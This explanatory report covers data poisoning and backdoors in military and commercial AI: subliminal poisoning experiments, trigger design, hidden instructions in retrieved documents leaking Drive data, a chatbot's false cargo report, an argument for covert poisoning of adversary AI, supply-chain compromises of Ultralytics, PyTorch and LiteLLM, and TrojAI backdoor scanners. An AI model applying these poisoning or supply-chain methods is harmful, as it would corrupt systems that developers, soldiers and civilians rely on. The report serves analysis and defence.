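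ExecutiveGov overstates the result when it reports that the attack works on a model "of any size", because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and leading models are much bigger. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant and of limited use to an enemy, since operators would notice it at once. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor they planted, which made a model switch from English to German.

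Their fine-tuning experiment is more worrying for a military developer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. An attacker can't poison fine-tuning data just by publishing a web page, but might do so through a contractor who helps write it.

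The 250 documents were also guaranteed to be in the training set. Developers filter web text and remove duplicates, so an outsider would have to publish more than 250 pages. If one page in ten survived, publishing 2,500 would get 250 into the training set on average, and that many pages would still be cheap to publish.

### Poison that passes inspection

A developer might search a supplier's data for suspicious content, or train a test model on it and see what the model learns. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that would pass both checks.

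Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on only these lists never answered in German. The researchers then repeated the training, adding 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on this mix answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

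The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. A person reading the lists would find nothing to remove. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research round-up, reports that subliminal poisoning can survive even idealised filters and can pass between different base models.

The more surprising result is that clean data made the poison work. Clarke and colleagues think the explanation is that "Michael" and number lists always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the number lists, which don't come up in normal conversation. The clean lists break that link, because they show the same task without the hidden trait, and leave the name as the better clue. Their simplified formula for the share of the trait that the model learns to show with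 the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones ($q = 0$) leaves it at 0.03.

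The effect also appears outside language models and subliminal learning. The team trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the label "7", along with other digits that had correct labels. When the researchers put the patch on digits that they had never poisoned, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them "7". After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4, the share rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, it stayed at 0.3% or less.

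An army that tested a supplier's images on their own might therefore find no backdoor, then activate one by mixing in its own clean images of the same vehicles. Testing the model trained on the full mixture would be better, although the army would still need to guess the trigger. So far the evidence comes from two small language models and a digit classifier, with poisoned data that the researchers built.

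These findings are compatible with the ones on gibberish. Souly and colleagues weakened a backdoor by continuing to train on clean text after the poisoning, whereas Clarke and colleagues mixed closely matching clean examples with the poisoned ones. Even in that mix, too much clean data weakened the effect.

### Chatbots and classified intelligence

The US military now uses commercial language models on a large scale. GenAI.mil, its main platform for them, had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. They use it for purposes ranging from office work to military planning and combat operations. The same article describes a US Navy strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfectly aligned systems.

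ExecutiveGov points out that commercial models learn partly from public text. An outsider might therefore be able to poison a model used on GenAI.mil by planting text online, though nobody has reported a poisoned model there. Running the platform on a secure network wouldn't prevent this, because the poison would already be in the model's parameters when the model was installed.

Some models also help choose targets. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe tools that combine large amounts of intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. In their hypothetical example, a system uses intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts to produce a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level. An enemy would find it hard to fake the satellite images but could easily write the posts. Requiring support for each target from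 a source the public can't edit would help, but only if the system shows analysts which sources it used.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways list poisoning among the failures that researchers have observed in experiments and that could plausibly affect operations, but they don't cite a case from a war. They note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover these systems, because a person still makes the final decision.

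Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a CNN report about an incident in spring 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the mistake.

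CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. Nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved, but someone who had poisoned the chatbot or planted false open-source material would have benefited from the same weaknesses. The second use of AI was particularly harmful because it made a chatbot's guess look like the work of an intelligence service. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* cites experts who say the US government has no single standard for verifying what such tools produce.

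### Poisoned training data and false search results

Many chatbots search the web or a document store when a user asks a question, and add the results to the model's input. If the results include a false article, the model may repeat its claims, but the model's parameters don't change. Blocking the website solves the problem, and the answer often includes a link that lets the user check the source. If the article was in the training data instead, the user has no link to follow, and removing the article's influence may require retraining. Hershkovitz treats both cases as data poisoning, but they need different defences.

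Documents that a chatbot retrieves can also contain hidden instructions, an attack that is closer to evasion than to poisoning. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which such a document caused ChatGPT to leak personal data from a user's Google Drive.

The best-known real campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov cites a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. It also reports a finding by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network. Hershkovitz writes that the network has placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers might collect it for training.

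Researchers have documented the websites, the Wikipedia material and the chatbots' citations. A citation usually suggests that the chatbot found the page in a search, although a model can also reproduce a web address from its training data. Whether the network has changed what any model learned remains conjecture, and there is no public evidence that it has misled a military system. Flooding the web with a claim isn't a backdoor, because it involves no trigger, but it could make a model more likely to repeat the claim to any user.

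Hershkovitz concludes that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical, but the four cases cited in support are weaker evidence than they first appear. Two are the Pravda network and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly corrupted in 2016 by talking to it. The other two are research, one a study of models that set doses of the drug warfarin and the other the work on LAION and Wikipedia by Carlini and colleagues, who did not alter either public source. None of the four involves a weapon or an intelligence system. Hershkovitz also warns that an enemy could plant dormant poisoning in peacetime to take effect in a crisis. The absence of known military cases is therefore only limited reassurance.

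His most useful point for intelligence work is that people and models increasingly learn from the same sources. An analyst who checks a chatbot's wrong answer against Wikipedia may be reading the article that caused the error, and will mistake the agreement for confirmation. He advises agencies to record where their data came from, run exercises in which analysts receive plausible but wrong answers from AI, and plan for some poisoning to succeed.

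### Poisoning as a covert weapon

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, US Army lawyer Maj. Aaron Conti argues that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia, so that enemy drones, for example, might misidentify American vehicles. He writes that poisoning costs little compared with finding and removing it, and that even the suspicion of it could push an enemy back to slower, human decisions.

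Conti would rely on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, meaning activities intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the United States acknowledging its role. Such an operation needs a formal presidential finding and notice to Congress. An intelligence agency could lead it with technical help from the military, and Conti cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent for such cooperation. He thinks the most effective but riskiest method would be to recruit an engineer who works on the enemy's AI.

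The law of armed conflict generally doesn't bind such operations in peacetime, but Conti wants planners to use its principles as a guide. They should target military rather than civilian systems, expect a concrete military advantage, and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He concedes that an adversary could retaliate in kind, and that the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. An enemy whose poisoned system killed civilians could also blame the United States.

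The experiments give reason to doubt that planners could control the effects so precisely. TNO's poisoned detectors labelled civilian cars as military trucks even without the trigger. An army using such a detector might fire on the cars, although the attacker had chosen a purely military target. Prompts that resemble a trigger can also set off the planted behaviour. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a language model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful or hostile ones, 15.7% of the time with the exact trigger and 9.5% of the time with a similar prompt, which was still about twice the untrained model's rate.

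Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, raises a broader objection in *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), also for the Lieber Institute. He contrasts data poisoning with contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel, which does limited harm to civilians. Datasets move between military and civilian users, so poisoned data meant for a targeting system might end up in a hospital's software or an aid agency's logistics, and it may be impossible to remove completely.

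The strength of this objection depends on the method. If an engineer corrupts a classified set of radar images, the poison will probably stay in a few military models. If an agency plants false pages on the open web, it can't control who trains on them, and its own country's developers may be among the first to do so. Conti prefers a human agent, which answers part of the objection, but he also lists academic pipelines and data repositories as possible points of entry, and civilians may use those too.

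White also sees a gap in the law. Humanitarian law applies during an armed conflict, when a poisoning operation likely to cause injury or damage may count as an attack. But states would mostly poison data before a war, when those rules don't yet apply, and later harm doesn't bring the earlier act under them. Human rights law covers only some of the remaining cases.

White proposes to fill the gap with the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision that applies basic humanitarian principles to cases treaties don't cover. Under his reading, states would have to ask whether harm to civilians was foreseeable, how essential the affected systems were, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. He admits that most lawyers confine the clause to armed conflict, and that it wouldn't provide clear rules or identify who was responsible.

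Poisoning could also start or widen a conflict. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that an attack meant only to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation. By contrast, Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, and that escalation will depend on physical damage and casualties rather than on whether AI was involved. It accepts, however, that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for miscalculation. The Chinese ship incident supports this view. Boarding the ship would have been just as dangerous if a human analyst had misread the cargo manifest, but the chatbot made it easy to turn the mistake into a convincing report.

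## Compromised open-source software: the Ultralytics attack

An attacker who can't plant examples in a training set can instead target the software that processes the data. In December 2024, someone got malicious code into Ultralytics, a free Python package for training and running YOLO detectors. TNO had tried to poison detectors of this family through their training data. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the package had 61 million downloads. The attacker used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency and collected some of their data, but investigators found no sign that any detector had been tampered with.

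### Four malicious releases

The malicious code reached users through the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where most Python developers get packages. The times below are in UTC and come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

| Release | Available | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 Dec 20:51 to 5 Dec 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Mined cryptocurrency once a program created a YOLO model |
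| 8.3.42 | 5 Dec 12:47 to 13:47 | 1 h | The same |
| 8.3.45 | 7 Dec 01:41 to 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Sent environment variables and a list of files to the attacker |
| 8.3.46 | 7 Dec 02:27 to 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux once a program imported the package |

Mining uses all the available processing power, so it was easy to notice. Users complained that their processors were running at 100%. Google Colab, a service that lends people computers for running Python, detected the mining and suspended some users' accounts. The first complaint came about three hours after the first release, but the release stayed up for another nine and a half hours.

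The maintainers meant version 8.3.42 as a safe replacement, but they hadn't found the source of the problem, and ReversingLabs, a security company, found the same malicious code in that version. Version 8.3.43, released later that day, was clean. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of security problems, also lists 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, but Schulz and colleagues found no malicious code in either.

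Besides mining cryptocurrency, the attacker used version 8.3.45 to collect environment variables. These are settings that a program inherits from the computer it runs on, and they often include passwords and access keys. The software sent them to a free web service that kept only the first 100 messages per address. The address for Linux computers filled up in 43 seconds. Each computer sent two messages, so about 50 computers had sent data by then, and 44 of them were running automated jobs on GitHub, the site where Ultralytics and many other projects keep their code.

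### Why the package differed from its source code

Anyone can read the Ultralytics source code on GitHub. An automated process on GitHub's computers makes releases by copying that code, building an installable package and uploading it to PyPI. The process saves time by keeping some files in a cache for later builds.

The attacker corrupted this cache, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*. Snyk traces the break-in to two changes that an outsider proposed to the project. Anyone can propose changes to an open-source project, and Ultralytics ran automatic formatting checks on these proposals. The checks treated part of the attacker's proposal as a command and ran it with access to the project's cache and secrets, before any maintainer had approved it. The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported a flaw of this type in August 2024. Ultralytics fixed it the same day but reintroduced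 it ten days later.

The next release build reused the corrupted files and put the miner into the package. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the miner. Several users compared the package with the source and reported the difference.

For the last two releases, the attacker skipped the build process and uploaded packages straight to PyPI with a publishing token, a secret string that lets its holder publish new versions. Ultralytics had already switched to Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives the build process a short-lived credential, but nobody had revoked the old token, which the build process could still read.

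Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, called the attack sophisticated. William Woodruff, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, disagreed (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). He pointed out that the attacker had used a ready-made script to exploit a kind of weakness that researchers had documented since at least 2021. He considered Ultralytics "very lucky" that the attacker had installed nothing worse than a miner.

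### What the same access could do to a detector

The malicious code ran inside the program that trains and runs the detector, with that program's permissions. An attacker with other aims could have used this access in the following ways, none of which happened.

During training, the code could change labels after the program had read them from disk. Every file in the dataset would remain correct, so neither a human reviewer nor a screening method such as AutoDetect would find anything wrong. The code could also alter the loss, which would give the attacker the control over training that BadDet+ requires.

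Malicious code could change the output of a detector in use, for example by lowering the score for "tank" below the alert threshold whenever a certain marking is in view. The code could also copy the training images, from which an enemy could learn which of its vehicles the army had photographed and from which angles.

Uninstalling the package removes code that mines cryptocurrency or lowers the detector's scores, but a backdoor learned in training stays in the detector's weights. To remove it, the developer would have to find and retrain every model trained while the malicious release was installed.

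### What is known about military users

Schulz and colleagues, Snyk and PyPI name no military victim of the attack. TNO's experiments show that defence researchers work with YOLO detectors, but not that any army's detectors depend on the Ultralytics package. Some contractors probably use the package, though this is an inference from its being free, popular and made for object detection.

There is firmer evidence that people in the armed forces have installed public packages carelessly. In 2016, an undergraduate uploaded packages with names very similar to those of popular ones, to see who would install them by mistake. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) reports that the packages ended up on 23 US government accounts and two US military accounts.

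Training on computers without an internet connection would protect an army from some of these attacks. The Ultralytics miner had to download a program and contact a mining service, so it would have failed on such a computer. But code that swaps labels needs no connection, and would work once someone brought the package in on a disk. Slow approval of new software would also have helped, because all four releases were removed within hours.

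### An early warning

Lohn wrote *Poison in the Well* three and a half years before the Ultralytics attack. He argued that machine learning depends on shared code libraries, pretrained models and datasets, which developers trust without checking. Google had cut the code of its translation service from 500,000 lines to 500 by switching to neural networks, but those 500 lines relied on TensorFlow, a library with 2.5 million lines. TensorFlow's security page listed two vulnerabilities for 2019 and 34 for 2020. TensorFlow also depended on NumPy, another library, where researchers found a flaw in 2019 that let attackers run any code they liked.

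He also found that libraries rarely checked whether a downloaded model or dataset was the file its publisher had released. Some of those that did check used MD5, a hash function that had been broken years earlier. An attacker could prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same MD5 hash, then replace the harmless file with the malicious one.

The incidents since then support Lohn's warning about code better than his warning about data, because no one has documented a military detector failing due to a poisoned public dataset. So far, the known attackers of AI packages have mostly wanted money or passwords, but Lohn shows that states use the same route against ordinary software. He cites Russia's SolarWinds operation and unauthorised code, which others have attributed to China, in firewalls made by Juniper Networks. Part of the Juniper code was a secret password that resembled a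 programmer's debugging note, and it went unnoticed for two years. A state that wanted to sabotage a detector would have good reason to hide its work just as carefully, so the few hours it took to discover the Ultralytics miner are a poor guide to how long sabotage would go unnoticed.

### The fake PyTorch package

Ultralytics runs on top of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, according to CERN's *ultralytics 8.4.113*, a copy of its project page. Two years earlier, PyTorch's nightly version, an experimental build for people who want the latest changes, was also compromised. In *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* (2022), the PyTorch Foundation told anyone who had installed the nightly version on Linux in those six days to uninstall it immediately.

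This attacker used a technique that security researchers call dependency confusion, which didn't require breaking into anything. The nightly version of PyTorch needed a component called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own package index. The attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI. The installer checked both places and, as Sophos explains, gave PyPI precedence, so it fetched the fake.

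According to Bitdefender, the fake package read files in the user's home folder, including keys for logging in to other computers. It sent them out disguised as DNS queries, the requests a computer makes to look up web addresses. Its creator later claimed, according to Wiz (2022), to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, but victims had no way to check either claim.

### Model files that run code

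Pickle, a Python format that PyTorch has traditionally used, is one of the model formats that can carry hidden code. It stores an object's data along with instructions for rebuilding the object. Some of those instructions can call functions, so an attacker can add one that downloads and starts a program. Ultralytics still loaded its model files through pickle in February 2026, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi ultralytics 8.4.16*.

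Scanners check such files for dangerous instructions, but they can only infer what an instruction is for. During the Ultralytics incident, a user pointed out that scanners on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had flagged several Ultralytics models as malicious. Schulz and colleagues concluded that these were false alarms. The scanners had flagged a Python function that attackers can misuse, but the files used it only to fetch an ordinary part of the detector.

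SafeTensors avoids the guesswork because its files contain the weights and a description of their layout, with no code to run. The code that turns those weights into a working detector must come from somewhere else, usually a package like Ultralytics, so a developer who switches to SafeTensors still has to trust that package.

### LiteLLM and the security scanner

LiteLLM is a package that lets one program send requests to many companies' language models. It is unrelated to detectors, but it is an attractive target because it often holds the access keys to all those models. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026.

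The first attack came through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's build process ran to scan software for known vulnerabilities. Attackers had broken into Trivy through the same kind of automation flaw as at Ultralytics, according to Akamai, and released a version that stole passwords and keys. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build process always installed the newest Trivy without checking its hash. It therefore installed the malicious version, which exposed LiteLLM's publishing token.

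On 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. These searched for cloud passwords, login keys and database credentials and sent them to the attackers. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index and timed both the upload and the quarantine.

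A programming mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. It ran whenever Python started and then started Python again, so copies multiplied until one user's computer ran out of memory, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in this attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

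LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. It signed its releases and let only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, publish them, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. On 21 October, the new process still "built, signed and published" a malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026).

Early reports attributed the attack to access tokens left in log files. LiteLLM's later analysis, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, traced it to a master key published by accident in May. The team spotted the mistake and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. The attacker used the key to obtain a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, and then the tokens of two more engineers. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its release rules so that any two engineers could release bug fixes. The attacker started the release as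 one engineer and approved it as another. Users downloaded the poisoned release about 49,000 times in under two hours.

### Which defences would have worked

The table shows whether each defence, if already in place, would have stopped the malicious code from reaching a user. The project is responsible for isolating its builds, while the other defences mostly depend on the user.

| Defence | Ultralytics, first two releases | Ultralytics, last two releases | Fake torchtriton | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
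|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three-day delay before installing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Signed build records | No | Yes | Not yet available | Yes, had LiteLLM used them | Only with a check of the source's name |
| Isolated builds | Yes | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| Safer model formats | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lists of components | No | No | No | No | No |

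Pinning means recording the exact version and hash of every package, so that the installer rejects anything else. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March fetched the newest version automatically, and pinning would have protected those users. But a developer who updated the pinned version during the attack would have recorded the malicious file's hash and kept reinstalling that file.

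The pin must also be a hash rather than a label. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle of the software, was unaffected by the March attack because it pinned its components. In October, the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to a malicious image for about two and a half hours, so anyone relying on them could have received it.

PyPI also recommends setting the installer to ignore packages that are less than, for example, three days old. That would have been long enough to avoid the malicious releases of Ultralytics and LiteLLM, which were available for about 12 hours at most. The fake torchtriton was available for about five days, so the delay would have protected only people who installed it in the first three. Waiting also postpones security fixes, so PyPI advises making exceptions for them. Users who had installed the new releases raised the alarm about Ultralytics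 and, in March, about LiteLLM. If everybody waited, the researchers who scan new packages would have to find the malware instead.

A signed build record identifies the source code and automated process that produced a package. PyPI introduced these records in November 2024, a few weeks before the Ultralytics attack. The first two malicious releases had valid records because the project's real build process had produced those releases from the real source code. The records could not show that the build cache was corrupt, but they helped investigators rule out a stolen token and look for a fault in the build. The last two releases had no records, so an installer that required them would have rejected both. Few installers could have required records at the time, because only 9% of the 360 most downloaded packages had them for their latest release, according to Gooding.

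In October 2026, the record for LiteLLM's Docker image listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker had pointed the build at a lookalike copy of the project. A program comparing the two names would have detected the extra hyphen, which a tired person might have missed.

Isolated builds keep outsiders' proposals and third-party tools away from the files and secrets that a project uses for releases. With isolation, the attacker could not have corrupted Ultralytics' cache and probably could not have stolen its token. Running Trivy where it couldn't read the publishing token would probably have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM too. Isolation did not help in October, when the attacker had the owner's access and could rewrite the release process.

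Safer model formats would not have stopped any of these attacks, because none of them used a malicious model file.

A list of software components shortens the search after an attack, though it doesn't block the attack either. LiteLLM warned that some victims had never chosen to install it, because another package had brought it in. An organisation with a full list could find those computers in minutes. Lohn wanted such lists to cover datasets and pretrained models as well as code. He also proposed a government-approved collection of versions known to be good, which would work much like pinning, with experts choosing the versions.

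### Why these checks miss a learned backdoor

Suppose a contractor trains a vehicle detector on an isolated computer with pinned packages, saves it in SafeTensors format and signs a record of how it was made. If an attacker had already planted a trigger in 5% of the training images, the detector could have a backdoor and still pass every check. The package hashes would match because nobody changed the packages, the build record would be accurate, and the model file would contain no code.

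These defences establish where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it since. They would miss the poisoning in this case, because the attacker altered the images before the contractor received them and ordinary training then carried the alteration into the model's weights. Reading the finished file wouldn't help either, because a reviewer can't pick out a trigger among millions of weights the way they can recognise a line of code that starts a miner. This is why programmes such as TrojAI test how the finished model behaves. If someone later discovers the poisoning, the list of components would at least show which detectors the contractor had trained on those images.

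## TrojAI: searching finished models for planted triggers

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, was a US research programme to develop software that finds backdoors in finished models. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in 2019 as a two-year effort, extended it in 2022 and published the final report in January 2026.

IARPA's web page for the programme, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. In the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that many organisations buy or download models and have little or no access to the training data. TrojAI therefore concentrated on methods that start from the finished model. Screening a dataset for poisoned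 images, as AutoDetect does, was largely outside its scope.

### How the rounds worked

TrojAI ran as a series of competitions, called rounds, each covering one type of model, such as image classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors or language models. In total, NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the research teams to examine, about half of which had backdoors.

They divided the models in most rounds into three sets. They published the first set with the answers so that teams could develop scanners, which are programs that inspect a model and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor. NIST kept the second set secret on its own computers and ran the scanners that teams submitted on machines with no network connection. A public leaderboard showed the scores. They used the third set, also secret, to check whether teams had tuned their scanners to the second set through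 repeated submissions. In later rounds they published fewer models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to imitate the situation of a buyer who has little to compare a model with.

NIST first scored the scanners by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability a scanner gave the right answer. A scanner that gave a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor got a penalty of 2.3, and one that gave it 99.9% got 6.9. Early scanners were often right but badly calibrated, and teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. The programme later switched to AUROC, which depends only on whether backdoored models get higher scores than clean ones, so a buyer can't assume that a scanner with a high AUROC reports accurate probabilities.

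For the early image rounds, the test team pasted traffic signs onto street photographs, put a coloured polygon on some of the signs and changed the labels for those images. Later triggers included whole-image colour filters, and polygons that worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. To make a trigger work on only one class, the team also put the polygon on other signs and left their labels correct, so the model had to learn the combination of polygon and class. In the object detection rounds, a trigger could change an object's class, delete its box, move the box or add a false one. In one example, a patch on a single zebra made the detector miss that animal but still find the rest of the herd.

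These backdoors were much more reliable than TNO's, whose best success rate was about 52%. The test team designed its image triggers to work almost every time.

### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of the change. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), it requires no knowledge of the trigger or of the model's outputs. The usual procedure has four steps:

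1. Gather many models of the same kind, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Summarise each model's weights as a list of numbers, such as the average, spread and extremes of each layer.
3. Train a simple classifier on these lists to separate the two groups.
4. Summarise the suspect model in the same way and let the classifier estimate the probability of a backdoor.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego found a trace that is easy to understand. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger turns every kind of object into a "truck", the truck row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the others, and large positive weights build up in it. The researchers add up each row and apply Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme sum and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the sums. Suppose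 five classes have sums of 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 5.0. Then

$$Q = \frac{5.0 - 2.4}{5.0 - 2.0} \approx 0.87$$

With five values, a result above about 0.71 counts as an outlier at the usual 95% level, so the last class is suspicious. The test can work on a single model, but only for backdoors that affect every class. Examples of clean and backdoored models help set the threshold, because some designs naturally vary more than others.

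A finer method compares individual weights. It calculates how the suspect model's weights differ from those of a reference model, such as the public model it was fine-tuned from, then fits a logistic regression to the 1,000 differences that best separate clean from backdoored models. Reese and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 in the last image classification round and 0.96 in the first object detection round. In the second object detection round, which had more varied datasets and model designs, the method scored 0.52, about the same as guessing.

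Comparing individual weights makes sense only if a given weight plays the same role in every model. In models trained from scratch it doesn't, because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections rearranges the weights without changing what the model does. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes the effect of this ordering. For one set of traffic sign classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90. But for models fine-tuned from a common original, sorting discards useful information, and in one case it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

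Weight analysis tends to get harder as models grow, since a backdoor's changes can be spread over more weights. The need for example models is a bigger obstacle for an army, because the buyer of a one-off radar classifier won't have dozens of clean and backdoored versions of it and would have to train them. For small classifiers of clothing pictures, 20 example models were enough for an AUROC above 0.95, and the method still worked when the suspect models had a different kind of trigger from the examples. Nobody has shown that so few would be enough for a large detector. Even when the method correctly flags a model, it gives the buyer only a probability and doesn't show the trigger.

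### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, the scanner looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign many different images to that class. A small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor, but a clean model usually requires a much bigger change.

Neural Cleanse, an early and influential method, does this with a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$. The mask is 1 at pixels that the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere. For a class $t$, the scanner solves

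$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x_n + m\odot p),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are clean images of other classes, $f$ is the model, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first part is the average loss for class $t$, which is small when the model gives that class a high score. The second part is the number of covered pixels multiplied by $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ penalizes large patches more heavily.

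Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it label anything with a small orange square as a "truck", and the scanner tests that class on pictures of tanks and buses with $\lambda = 0.01$. The table compares three candidates.

| Candidate | Pixels covered | "Truck" score | Loss | Loss + size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Orange square | 30 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
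| Picture of a truck | 900 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.01 |

The orange square has the lowest total. The scanner isn't given the square, so it starts from a random pattern. It uses the model's gradients to calculate how each pixel affects the total, adjusts the pattern and mask slightly, and repeats. Then it does the same for the other classes. If the smallest patches that work cover 700 pixels for "tank", 800 for "bus" and 30 for "truck", the model probably has a backdoor that makes it output "truck".

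Triggers that work on only one class make the search much longer, because the scanner has to test every pair of original and target classes. A model with 80 classes has 6,320 such pairs. K-Arm, a scanner from Purdue University, switches between searches instead of finishing each one before starting the next. It mostly continues the search whose patch is small or shrinking fastest, with some random choices in case the right patch shrinks slowly at first. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with earlier scanners.

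Object detectors are even harder to scan, because each image produces many candidate boxes and the patch could go in many places. The first object detection round allowed ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It first uses a few clean images to pick the pairs of classes most likely to be involved. Then it places a patch near an object and tries to change all the surrounding boxes to the target class. After a few steps, it concentrates on the boxes whose scores for that class have risen most. It also restricts the patch to polygons, which suits the triggers TrojAI used.

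### Results on images

The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in the image rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, four rounds, 2020–21 | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

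Weight analysis worked best when the models had a common origin. If someone fine-tunes a well-known public model to add a backdoor and republishes it, a scanner can examine how its weights differ from the original's. Trigger inversion worked better on the varied detectors of February 2023, and Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions.

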